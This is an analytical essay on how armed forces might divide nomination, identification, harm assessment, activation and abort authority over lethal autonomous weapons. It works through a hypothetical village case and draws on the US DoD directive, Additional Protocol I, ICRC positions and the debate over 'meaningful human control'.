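# Dividing authority over lethal autonomous weapons between near and distant operators

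## Who directs an autonomous weapon, and from where

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that fit this definition predate most of the debate about them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, cites Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar emitters, as arguably an early example, and the V2U, a Russian munition from 2025, as a recent one.

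People still direct an autonomous weapon. Someone decides to send it, sets where it may search and for what, and may be able to call it off. A soldier within sight of the target could do some of this, and so could a commander in another province. Armed forces have to decide how to divide these powers between them. This is a question of law and military organisation, and also of evidence, because a good division depends on who knows what is happening at the target.

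In a hypothetical case, a patrol lies in a drainage ditch 800 metres from the edge of a village, and someone near the houses is firing a mortar at it from the back of a truck. At battalion headquarters, a controller, who is certified to clear air attacks, watches the village on a delayed video feed. The commander of the operation is 300 kilometres away with a legal adviser. A loitering autonomous weapon circles over the village. It is a small armed aircraft that can wait above an area, search for a given type of target and dive on what it finds. Who should be able to activate it, and who should be able to stop it?

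The patrol leader is a near operator, someone close enough to observe the target area directly or with their own instruments. The controller and the commander are distant operators, who know the village only through images, reports and data that others send them.

### What makes the weapon autonomous

The American definition depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The Department of Defense describes target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. If the controller finds the mortar truck on the screen, marks it and sends the weapon after it, a person has selected the target. The weapon is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself, tracks the truck behind trees and times its own dive. If the controller instead tells the weapon to search the northern edge of the village for any truck with a mortar on it, the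 weapon selects the target and is autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current directive uses "operator" where the 2012 edition used "human operator". The directive defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is unclear when targets move. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too broad to count. In a hypothetical scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful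 attack on what the drones found instead. Outdated information, with no change to the software, could thus lead a weapon aimed by a person to start selecting its own targets.

A human-supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense calls it "operator-supervised" and requires it to be designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Intervening in time is hard for a controller who watches delayed video. If the weapon turns towards the wrong truck, the video may not show the turn until after the impact.

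The term "remotely piloted drone" describes where the operator is, not who selects the target. The directive calls such a drone a "remotely operated platform", meaning one that an operator who is not aboard actively controls. The Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026 that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about targeting and force to its human operator. A pilot on another continent may therefore choose each target personally, while a soldier on the battlefield who launches an autonomous weapon by hand chooses none.

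A weapon's category depends on how authority over it is divided as well as on its engineering, though much of the debate starts with the machine. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and may intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. Used that way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it could operate autonomously.

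### Five powers inside the word "control"

People who argue about these weapons often ask whether a human is "in the loop" (approving each attack), "on the loop" (watching and able to step in) or out of it. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, a Pentagon official promised that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". A battalion could not write an order from that sentence without knowing which human and which decisions the official meant.

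In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026), at the US Army War College, objects to the idea of the loop because whether a human is in it depends on where one draws it. He argues that humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. This is true, and it usefully draws attention to the choices people make before launch. But it is true of every autonomous weapon, however badly its owners use it, so it doesn't help decide whether the patrol leader or the controller should direct the weapon.

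Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate direct control, such as the ability to override the machine, from indirect control, meaning how far one can trust the machine's performance. They also cite American diplomats' argument in international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and yet exercise hardly any judgement, "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends.

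Within a single attack the word "control" covers at least five powers, and it pays to keep them apart.

Nominating a target means proposing that something be attacked. The patrol leader nominates one by reporting a mortar firing from beside a white wall. A nomination does not commit anyone to act, so a force can accept nominations from many people and from sensors.

Someone must then make a positive identification, soldiers' term for reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target. The patrol can hear the mortar and may see smoke, but perhaps only the controller, looking down into the yard, can tell the mortar truck from the farm truck parked next to it.

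Judging expected civilian harm is a separate task that requires different knowledge. A correctly identified mortar truck may be parked against an occupied house. Whoever makes this judgement needs to know who is in the buildings, what the warhead would do to a wall, and how much the attack would achieve. The commander can consult a lawyer and may have a map that marks the school, while the patrol may have seen a family go indoors ten minutes earlier.

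Activation is the human act after which the weapon may attack within the limits set for it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person has already picked the target by then. With an autonomous one, as A News points out, the operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. This changes the two previous powers. The people involved confirm a description of a target rather than a particular truck. They weigh the harm that might follow anywhere in the search area for as long as the weapon keeps searching, rather than the harm to a particular house. Whoever activates the weapon is therefore also vouching for its limits.

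The fifth power, called abort authority here, is the power to stop an attack that someone has permitted or begun. Its counterpart is what armed forces call release authority, the delegated power to permit a weapon's use in a given engagement. Different people can hold the two. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill requiring autonomous weapons to include methods for intervention or termination. The bill was still before Congress when the article was published. Such a rule would ensure that a means of stopping the weapon exists, but would not by itself determine who controls it.

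One person can hold all five powers, as when a soldier spots a vehicle, launches a munition and steers it. In our case, they could be split among three people. The patrol leader might nominate the truck, the controller confirm it and the commander accept the risk to the houses. The controller would then activate the weapon, and any of the three could call it off. Close air support already divides authority in a similar way, and its three procedures (Type 1, 2 and 3 control) differ in what the controller must see. Alternatively, the patrol leader might activate the weapon within an area that the commander had approved an hour earlier. Both arrangements have "a human in control", but they would fail in quite different ways.

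### Distance and knowledge are separate variables

Distance alone does not determine whether the patrol or the commander is better placed to direct the weapon. The patrol may know more because it is on the scene, and the commander may judge better because he or she is calm while the patrol is frightened. But neither position guarantees situational awareness, which is a person's current knowledge of where the enemy, friendly forces and civilians are and what they are doing.

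The patrol leader knows exactly where the patrol is, which nobody else may know as well, and hears each round as the mortar fires. But although the target is only 800 metres away, the leader may see almost none of it, because the patrol is lying in a ditch under fire and the first row of houses blocks the view. The leader is also trying to keep people alive and has little attention to spare for the far side of the village.

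The controller can see over the wall, but the video feed is delayed. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a feed that runs ten seconds behind shows the truck about 140 metres from where it is now. The same delay may hardly matter for a truck parked in a yard, unless someone walks into the yard.

The commander may have the widest knowledge of the three, drawn from several sensors, other units' reports and a record of who lives in the village, and may also have time to think. Some of this information may be hours old, and it has passed through other people and machines. The Department of Defense lists communications degradation, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure in these weapons, and the first three can also corrupt the information a distant operator receives. The patrol leader needs no data link to see what is nearby, but a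 good decoy can fool someone on the scene too.

The weapon's own sensors are closer to the truck than anyone is, and their data may be the most recent available. Information gathered at the target area, by people or sensors there, is called local sensing. A link can send the weapon's data to the controller within moments, giving a distant operator local information. The patrol may get none of it if it carries no screen. Anyone dividing authority therefore has to ask where each candidate is and, separately, what each can know at the moment of decision and how old that knowledge is.

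### Command, delegation and rules of engagement

The authority to order an attack on the village comes from command, not from knowing the most about the village. Command is an officer's lawful authority over subordinates, together with responsibility for how they carry out orders. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) defines a chain of command as the designated succession of people through whom authority, direction and control pass in pursuit of a lawful objective. The patrol leader and the distant commander belong to the same chain. The controller may be outside it, clearing attacks on a commander's behalf without commanding the patrol.

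Commanders pass authority down that chain by delegating it. A commander allows a subordinate to make certain decisions within stated limits, can withdraw that permission, and remains answerable for giving it and for supervising its use. Deveraux warns against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels, since a rule that only a defence secretary or a theatre commander may approve an autonomous weapon "would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" that units seldom get to use. Under such a rule, a patrol taking mortar fire in a ditch would need approval from one of them before using the weapon. Commanders can delegate only to people, however. Deveraux recounts that government experts in the Geneva talks agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines, so activating a weapon does not make it a subordinate.

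Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They must stay within the law and may be much stricter than the law. A rule might forbid any air attack within 500 metres of a village unless the distant commander approves it. The patrol leader's delegated authority would then not cover attacks within that distance, however clearly the leader could see the target. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the applicable rules. Outsiders often cannot check what those rules contain because some are classified, as Firlej and Taeihagh note of the American ones.

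### No published scheme to copy

No known published doctrine allocates authority over autonomous weapons by an operator's distance and the quality of their sensing. The American directive calls for appropriate care from all people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons, but it does not divide the five powers among them. It mentions an operator's position only to distinguish operators aboard the platform from those who are not.

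Deveraux, writing in his own name and not for the US Army, also finds detailed rules for developing and approving autonomous weapons but very little on using them. His proposal comes closest to a scheme for allocating authority. He would vary release authority by theatre and type of weapon, as American forces already do for some long-range missiles and remotely scattered mines. A joint task force or division would decide on the most contentious weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion would decide on less contentious ones. He would also add a planning checklist that includes engagement areas and a limit on how long a weapon may operate without human contact.

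This approach sorts decisions by rank and risk. Higher-ranking officers are often farther away, but a battalion commander can be in the ditch with the patrol. Release authority would also stay where it was if the controller's video froze or the patrol reached a rooftop with a clear view of the yard, though either event should make a force reconsider who decides.

The finding that no scheme exists is tentative because it rests mainly on American documents, and British, NATO or individual service doctrine may come closer to one. Some of the most likely sources are also not public. According to NDTV, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it, so the public has only the 2018 version. In June 2026 the White House ordered a new edition of the autonomy directive, due within 90 days, but no public text appears to have followed by early December. The Senate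 committee's draft bill would make a new robotics command responsible for developing doctrine, Liang reports. The Pentagon is also setting up its own Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memorandum obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Until then, anyone who has to divide authority must draw on the law of armed conflict, government policies, and the practice of close air support and air defence, where crews have long shared such decisions. The law comes first because it binds the patrol leader, the controller and the commander whatever their orders say.

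## What the law of armed conflict requires of the people who decide

Most of the relevant rules of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol does not mention autonomous weapons. It places duties on the parties to a conflict and on the people who fight for them, so a force that uses such a weapon has to work out which of its people owes which duty.

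### The rules, and whom they bind

Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as firing into a village without aiming at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object can gain or lose this status quickly. A farm truck carrying a mortar is a military objective, but it normally becomes a civilian object again once the crew removes the mortar and returns the truck to the farmer.

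The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol provides no formula for comparing the two. Both are forecasts, so whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on what the attacker had reason to expect, even if the actual harm turns out to be greater or smaller.

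Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions required in an attack. Article 36 applies long before any attack. When a state develops or buys a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Much of it still binds Americans as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats distinction, proportionality and each of the precautions as customary in its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC's online casebook explains that customary rules also cover wars against armed groups. The United States accepts the three principles too, and quotes them from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual in *Implementing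 International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the Geneva talks.

The disputes are about particular rules. In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States denied that Article 36 reflects customary law, although it reviews its weapons. The Protocol also presumes, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian and that a house is not serving a military purpose. The United States used to deny that this presumption was part of customary law. In July 2023 the U.S. Department of Defense added to its manual a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. It also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* noted.

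Weapons review affects who may use a weapon. The American commentaries recommend a new review when a force plans to use an existing weapon in a significantly different way from the one its lawyers first considered. If the lawyers approved the loitering weapon for a controller with a video feed, giving it to patrols without screens may require another review.

### Article 57, duty by duty

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. The duty has no minimum rank, so it applies to people in the field as well as those at headquarters.

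The next three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to be disproportionate. Quéguiner, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, relies mainly on the treaty article for an attacker's precautions but does not treat its list as exhaustive.

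In the village, the commander who approves the attack and the staff who plan it are clearly among these people. A patrol leader who only reports a mortar probably is not. But a patrol leader who activates the weapon inside an area the commander approved an hour earlier is deciding upon an attack, and takes on all three duties. Delegating activation therefore also delegates legal duties, perhaps to someone who cannot carry them out. For example, the patrol leader cannot verify that a truck behind the first row of houses is a lawful target.

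The United States stresses that a command carries out its duties under the law of armed conflict as a whole, so not every member performs every duty. In its example, a commander with the authority to direct the necessary resources may be the one who decides whether a precaution is feasible. A patrol leader cannot order a second surveillance drone over a village, for instance, but the battalion might be able to.

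An attack that has already been approved "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but the Protocol does not specify who must do this. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. A speaker at a round table in Sanremo described precautions in general in similar terms and saw no reason to reserve them for higher levels of command (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). Some states had wanted that restriction. Switzerland, for instance, accepted the duties in Article 57(2) only for officers at battalion level and above until it withdrew its reservation in 2005.

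On this reading, anyone who has the authority to abort an attack also has a legal duty to use it. If the patrol leader can stop the weapon and sees children running up to the truck, the leader must stop it, whoever ordered the attack. The customary duty, as the ICRC states it, is to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, but the Protocol's own sentence does not include the "feasible" qualification. The CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also says that the standard varies from one precaution to another.

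The law does not specify who must carry out two other duties. Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, as is often the case for a patrol under mortar fire. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A controller looking at three trucks on a screen can make that choice on the spot. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make it in advance by setting the weapon's limits, for example by excluding streets with occupied houses, because the weapon may attack the first truck that matches its target description.

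### What is feasible, and what a commander should know

The ICRC explains that "feasible" in this context means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The patrol leader need not stand up under fire to get a better view. The commander, who is not under fire, may have time to ask for another pass by a surveillance drone. The same article can therefore require more of a distant operator than of a near one.

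In the ICRC's view, attackers must meet the same legal standard when they choose an autonomous weapon. If the weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, but the controller could have selected the truck manually and watched the weapon until impact, the rules on precautions may require that slower method or an autonomous weapon that someone can quickly deactivate. The United States argues that a reliable autonomous function may itself be a precaution that reduces civilian casualties, especially where the alternative is artillery. Both claims can be true, and which one applies to the village depends on how well the weapon performed in tests and what else the force has available.

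Lawyers judge such decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a version of it in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test rules out hindsight, and the American commentaries also hold that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time.

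Decision-makers can still be at fault for what they don't know. The ICRC expects them to use all the sources reasonably available to them and to keep gathering information until the launch, and during the attack where feasible. The American manual, as the 2019 paper cites it, requires them to assess the available information in good faith. That wording alone might excuse an honest commander who never thought to ask the patrol what it could see, but the manual also requires feasible steps to verify the target, which makes that excuse much weaker.

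### When one person decides and another can see

In the village, the commander approves the attack and the controller activates the weapon at noon. Four minutes later, a family with a handcart walks up the road towards the truck. Trees hide them from the drone's camera, and only the patrol can see them.

No article of the Protocol explicitly requires a commander to arrange for a patrol to report back, but this duty seems to follow from the others. A patrol with a radio 800 metres from the target is a source of information reasonably available to the commander. And the duty to cancel an attack is of little use if the only people who learn the relevant facts can neither stop the attack nor reach anyone who can. So the commander should, where feasible, tell the patrol that the attack is under way, how long the weapon will search, what to watch for and whom to call. The patrol's report needs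 to reach whoever holds abort authority, who may be the controller.

This is an inference from the text, not a settled ruling. It also has limits, because the patrol may be too heavily engaged to keep watch or its radio may be broken. The commander may still be able to attack lawfully in those cases, but must be more cautious beforehand and estimate the civilian harm on the assumption that nobody is watching the road.

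The patrol leader's duties depend on his or her powers. A leader with abort authority must stop the attack, and one without it should report the family at once. The United States holds that all combatants must exercise due regard to reduce the risk to civilians, and that duty applies even when the chain of command assigns particular duties to others. A leader who does not know that an attack is coming can hardly be at fault for failing to report a family on a road.

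A report may also never reach the commander, for example if the patrol radios that there are civilians on the road and a duty officer at the battalion writes it down but forgets to pass it on. The commander may have acted reasonably on the information available at the time. According to the American commentaries, an individual's responsibilities can depend on their role and their authority to make the necessary decisions. But the state, as a party to the conflict, also has a duty to take precautions, and its headquarters had the warning. The state may therefore have breached Article 57 through a bad reporting system even if no officer committed a crime.

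### What counts as one attack

The weapon over the village destroys itself when it hits its first target. Suppose the battalion instead has one that carries four small missiles and can search for an hour after a single activation. It is unclear how many attacks its use would count as, because Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves open where one ends and the next begins.

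Whether the whole hour counts as one attack or each strike counts separately affects proportionality. Suppose the staff expect the weapon to find three mortar trucks. Two are in open fields, where a strike would probably harm no civilians, but the third is parked against an occupied house, and striking it is expected to kill four people. The commander weighs three trucks against four deaths if the hour is one attack, but must also weigh the third truck alone against those deaths if each strike is an attack. A commander could reasonably accept the first exchange and find the second excessive.

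The ICRC argues that the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a target, but that all these attacks begin when the weapon is activated. On this view, before the weapon starts searching, the commander must judge every strike it might make, anywhere in the search area and at any time during the hour. The ICRC's main reason is that humans must make the legal assessment and can only do so before the weapon takes over. This argument assumes part of what is in dispute, because it derives the start of an attack from the need for a human to assess it. The ICRC has firmer support in the 1996 treaty rules on mines, which apply several restrictions on attacks when soldiers lay a mine rather than when someone sets it off.

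Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have said that they assess the military advantage from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, as long as the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. It gives the example of loitering weapons sent against several radars as part of an attack on one air defence system, where each strike contributes to a common result. There is a fair case for weighing the destruction of the three mortars together if they form a single battery firing at the patrol, but not for unrelated trucks that happen to be in the same district.

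American practice leaves more room for a single judgement. The 2019 paper suggests that activating a weapon might not in itself be an attack. For example, a vehicle's protection system can be on all day without any missile arriving. The 2020 commentaries weigh the civilian harm expected from the "employment" of an autonomous weapon against an advantage that may include diverting enemy resources and influencing where enemy forces move. The weapon might bring these benefits by circling for an hour, regardless of what it hits. Counting them makes the strike on the truck by the house easier to justify, but is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close.

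Under either approach, the first judgement remains open to revision. If a market opens at half past twelve, the duty to suspend or cancel the attack applies to whatever the weapon has not yet struck. The faster the village changes, the more often somebody should reconsider the attack, so a one-hour activation in a busy place needs more attention than one over an empty field.

### Judging each target, or judging in advance

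Lawyers have argued about whether humans may lawfully leave the loop since at least November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, credit that report with starting a lively debate. The narrower question for the patrol, the controller and the commander is whether one of them must judge each target when the weapon strikes it, or whether a judgement at activation is enough.

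The argument for judging each target is that the facts can change quickly. A soldier becomes protected within seconds if he surrenders or is wounded and can no longer defend himself. There is no single agreed gesture of surrender, and the ICRC notes that some states read a white flag as a request to talk. It doubts that a weapon working from a generalised target description could interpret such signs. Vehicles raise the same problem when their status depends on their use. The ICRC warns that a weapon searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

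That warning applies directly to the village. A tank is a military objective by nature and usually looks like one. If the weapon can recognise the mortar itself, its target description is similarly stable. If it recognises only a truck with something long on the back, it may attack a farmer carrying pipes.

The ICRC accepts that, under existing law, users can make the necessary judgements in advance instead of approving every strike, provided that strict limits on targets, area and time allow them to foresee the possible strikes and ensure that all of them would be lawful. It wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. The ICRC bases these proposals largely on existing rules but acknowledges that states disagree about what those rules already require.

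The United States defends advance judgement by comparing autonomous weapons with anti-tank mines. Soldiers who lay a minefield across a mountain pass can comply with the law without knowing which tank will drive into it. According to the 2019 paper, a commander can respect distinction by intending to attack only military objectives and using a weapon that selects them with sufficient reliability. The United States argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that the weapon need not assess the law and might just have limits on where it can operate. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* also points out that the law has long covered automated weapons, including mines.

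Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics misunderstand distinction when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The principle forbids combatants to direct attacks at civilians or to attack indiscriminately. An ordinary bomb can't distinguish between targets, but its use may still be lawful because the people who dropped it made the distinction.

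The comparison with mines also supports the other side. The ICRC notes that armies used mines far less restrictively than most other autonomous weapons, with terrible consequences for civilians, and that most states eventually banned anti-personnel mines. A bomb is a better precedent in one respect, but it falls within seconds or minutes on a place someone chose, whereas the weapon over the village may search for an hour. The longer it searches, the less anyone can rely on a judgement made at noon to assess a strike at 12:50.

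Some legal scholars go further than the American government and argue that Article 57 requires a certain analysis, which a machine might one day perform as well as a person. This reading is hard to reconcile with the article's phrase "those who plan or decide", and the United States itself holds that the duties fall on combatants, not machines.

The Protocol's text better supports the case for advance judgement, because it requires feasible verification and a reasonable forecast but does not require a person to approve each target. Whoever activates the weapon must still have good grounds for believing that whatever it strikes will be a lawful target at that moment. That may be possible for warships in an empty stretch of sea, but it is much harder for trucks in a village, where the person activating the weapon may need to shorten the search or choose a weapon that leaves the choice of target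 to a human.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has produced a tool for testing such cases, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). Its scenarios cover lethal autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups. It appears to be the publication that UNIDIR first announced as *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026). The compendium deliberately offers no legal conclusions. Users are meant to bring their own doctrine and can test draft rules of engagement against the scenarios, so a force could test its division of authority before using it in the field. Persi Paoli and colleagues also report, from UNIDIR's earlier research, that many disagreements about these weapons come from much older disagreements about the law.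 The argument over attacks "as a whole" is one of these older disagreements.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

The person who activates the weapon is responsible for that decision. The American commentaries apply the same principle to designers, officials and commanders, and add that using a machine does not excuse anyone from legal responsibility. But a war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful result. A controller who activates the weapon knowing that it will attack any truck it finds may be guilty of launching an indiscriminate attack, while one who relied on sound tests and careful limits probably committed no crime if the weapon then hit a tractor. The United States maintains that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the law.

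Commanders are responsible for the unlawful attacks they order, and sometimes for those they fail to prevent. *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, a teaching case by Danzin in the ICRC's casebook, refers students to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under that article, a commander with effective control over forces can be liable if he or she knew, or should have known, that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a party to the statute, but customary law also recognises command responsibility. The state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, even if no guilty individual has been identified.

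Human Rights Watch and other critics argue that autonomy leaves a gap in legal responsibility. If an autonomous weapon strikes a tractor, the operator did not choose that target and may not have foreseen the strike, and the programmer was even further from the decision. Nobody can punish the weapon. Command responsibility doesn't easily fill the gap, because it concerns crimes by subordinates, and a weapon cannot commit a crime.

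The usual reply is that a human always decides to launch. Cherry (2021) concludes that existing law, together with responsible state policy and practice, provides enough command and control for lawful use. That argument handles reckless activation well, since launching a weapon without understanding what it might hit is a blameworthy choice. It handles honest mistakes less well, though these often go unpunished with ordinary weapons too, as when a pilot bombs the wrong house because of bad intelligence. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common, because whoever activates them relies on test results they can't check. The state can still owe compensation if the strike broke the law, but under the American view, victims of a genuine malfunction may not have even that claim.

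Dividing authority can make the problem worse. If the patrol leader nominates the target, the commander accepts the risk and the controller activates the weapon, each can claim to have relied on the other two. The United States suggests that automatic logs of a weapon's operation could help investigators. Such a log might show when the weapon selected the tractor, but investigators would also need a record of the radio traffic to find out whether the patrol had warned anyone about it.

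## What governments and treaty talks require of human control

The law of armed conflict requires someone to verify the target, weigh the expected harm and stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but it mostly leaves each armed force to decide who that is. Governments have written policies on human control of autonomous weapons, and diplomats have discussed it in Geneva for more than a decade. Nearly all the resulting documents call for human judgement or control, but they contain much less about which person should exercise it, what that person has to know, and when.

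If a rule requires only that some human exercise judgement, any of three people in the village example could satisfy it. The distant commander could do so by approving a search area at noon, the patrol leader by activating the weapon from the ditch, and the controller by approving a strike based on a frozen video.

### The American directive

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon's 2023 directive, requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this requirement applies to design, a weapon can meet it before being fielded, regardless of how troops later use the weapon. The directive does not divide the judgment between commanders and operators.

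The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and a drone that hunts for trucks in a village pose different problems. But the directive does not specify what level is appropriate for the drone, nor does it require a person to approve each target.

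It is more specific about time and place. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the commander allowed a half-hour search of the northern edge of the village, for example, the weapon should not be over the southern edge at 12:40. This rule holds the weapon to what people intended when they activated it, but does not help if the facts change within those limits. The family with the handcart reached the road four minutes after activation, well within the permitted time and area.

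The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the weapon's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These provisions come closest to specifying what an operator should know, but they mainly concern the condition of the weapon. A controller could see from the display that the weapon is working, armed and searching without knowing who is in the yard.

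Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Some weapons are exempt, notably supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The reviewers can examine how a force plans to use the weapon, but they may do so years before troops use it in combat.

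The directive therefore leaves open how a force should use these weapons, which Deveraux's proposal addresses. The White House has ordered a new edition that may settle part of this question, but outsiders still have only the 2023 text.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The best-known alternative to the American wording is "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, began calling for it in 2013. The following year, states held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and many delegations took up the phrase. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

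Article 36 argued that most people would reject a machine that used force with no human control at all, and would also reject an arrangement in which a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding what is going on. The word "meaningful" thus makes the person's knowledge part of the test, whereas the American phrase only implies this. The controller who approves a strike from a frozen video fails the test. The reference to individual attacks also affects when control must be exercised, although lawyers disagree about where one attack ends and the next begins.

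The American diplomats' example of an operator who presses a button by reflex is a good objection to the word "control" alone, but a weaker one to the full phrase "meaningful human control", because the campaigners used much the same example to illustrate control that isn't meaningful.

A more serious difficulty is that the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify how much control is enough. States can endorse it while disagreeing about every actual weapon, and an army can't train anyone to apply it. Researchers have tried to make it more concrete.

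### From a phrase to practical limits

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, 2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, divides human control into measures that a force can check. Some limit the weapon, for example by restricting what it may target, how long it may operate and how far it may travel. Others limit the environment, either by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out with warnings and barriers. The rest allow people to supervise the weapon and step in.

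The battalion could combine all three measures. It might set the weapon to attack only mortars, for ten minutes, along one stretch of road. It might also wait until the fields are empty, and have the controller watch throughout while the patrol reports by radio. The measures can partly substitute for one another, so a weapon that nobody can supervise needs tighter limits from the start. If the controller's feed fails, the battalion could shorten the search or keep it away from the houses.

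This scheme is much more useful to a planner than a general call for control, and it shows that people can exercise some control before launch and some during the attack. But it does not assign the measures to anyone. The commander might set the ten-minute limit, and the patrol leader might be the only one who can tell whether the fields are empty. If neither knows what the other is relying on, the force can have all three kinds of limit on paper and still send the weapon into a field with people in it.

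Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start with a five-level scale of the human's part in choosing each target, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, a person deliberates about a target and starts the attack. At the second, software proposes several targets and a person picks among them. At the third, software selects a target that a person must approve. At the fourth, software selects the target and a person has only a short time to veto the attack. At the bottom level, software selects the target and attacks with nobody involved.

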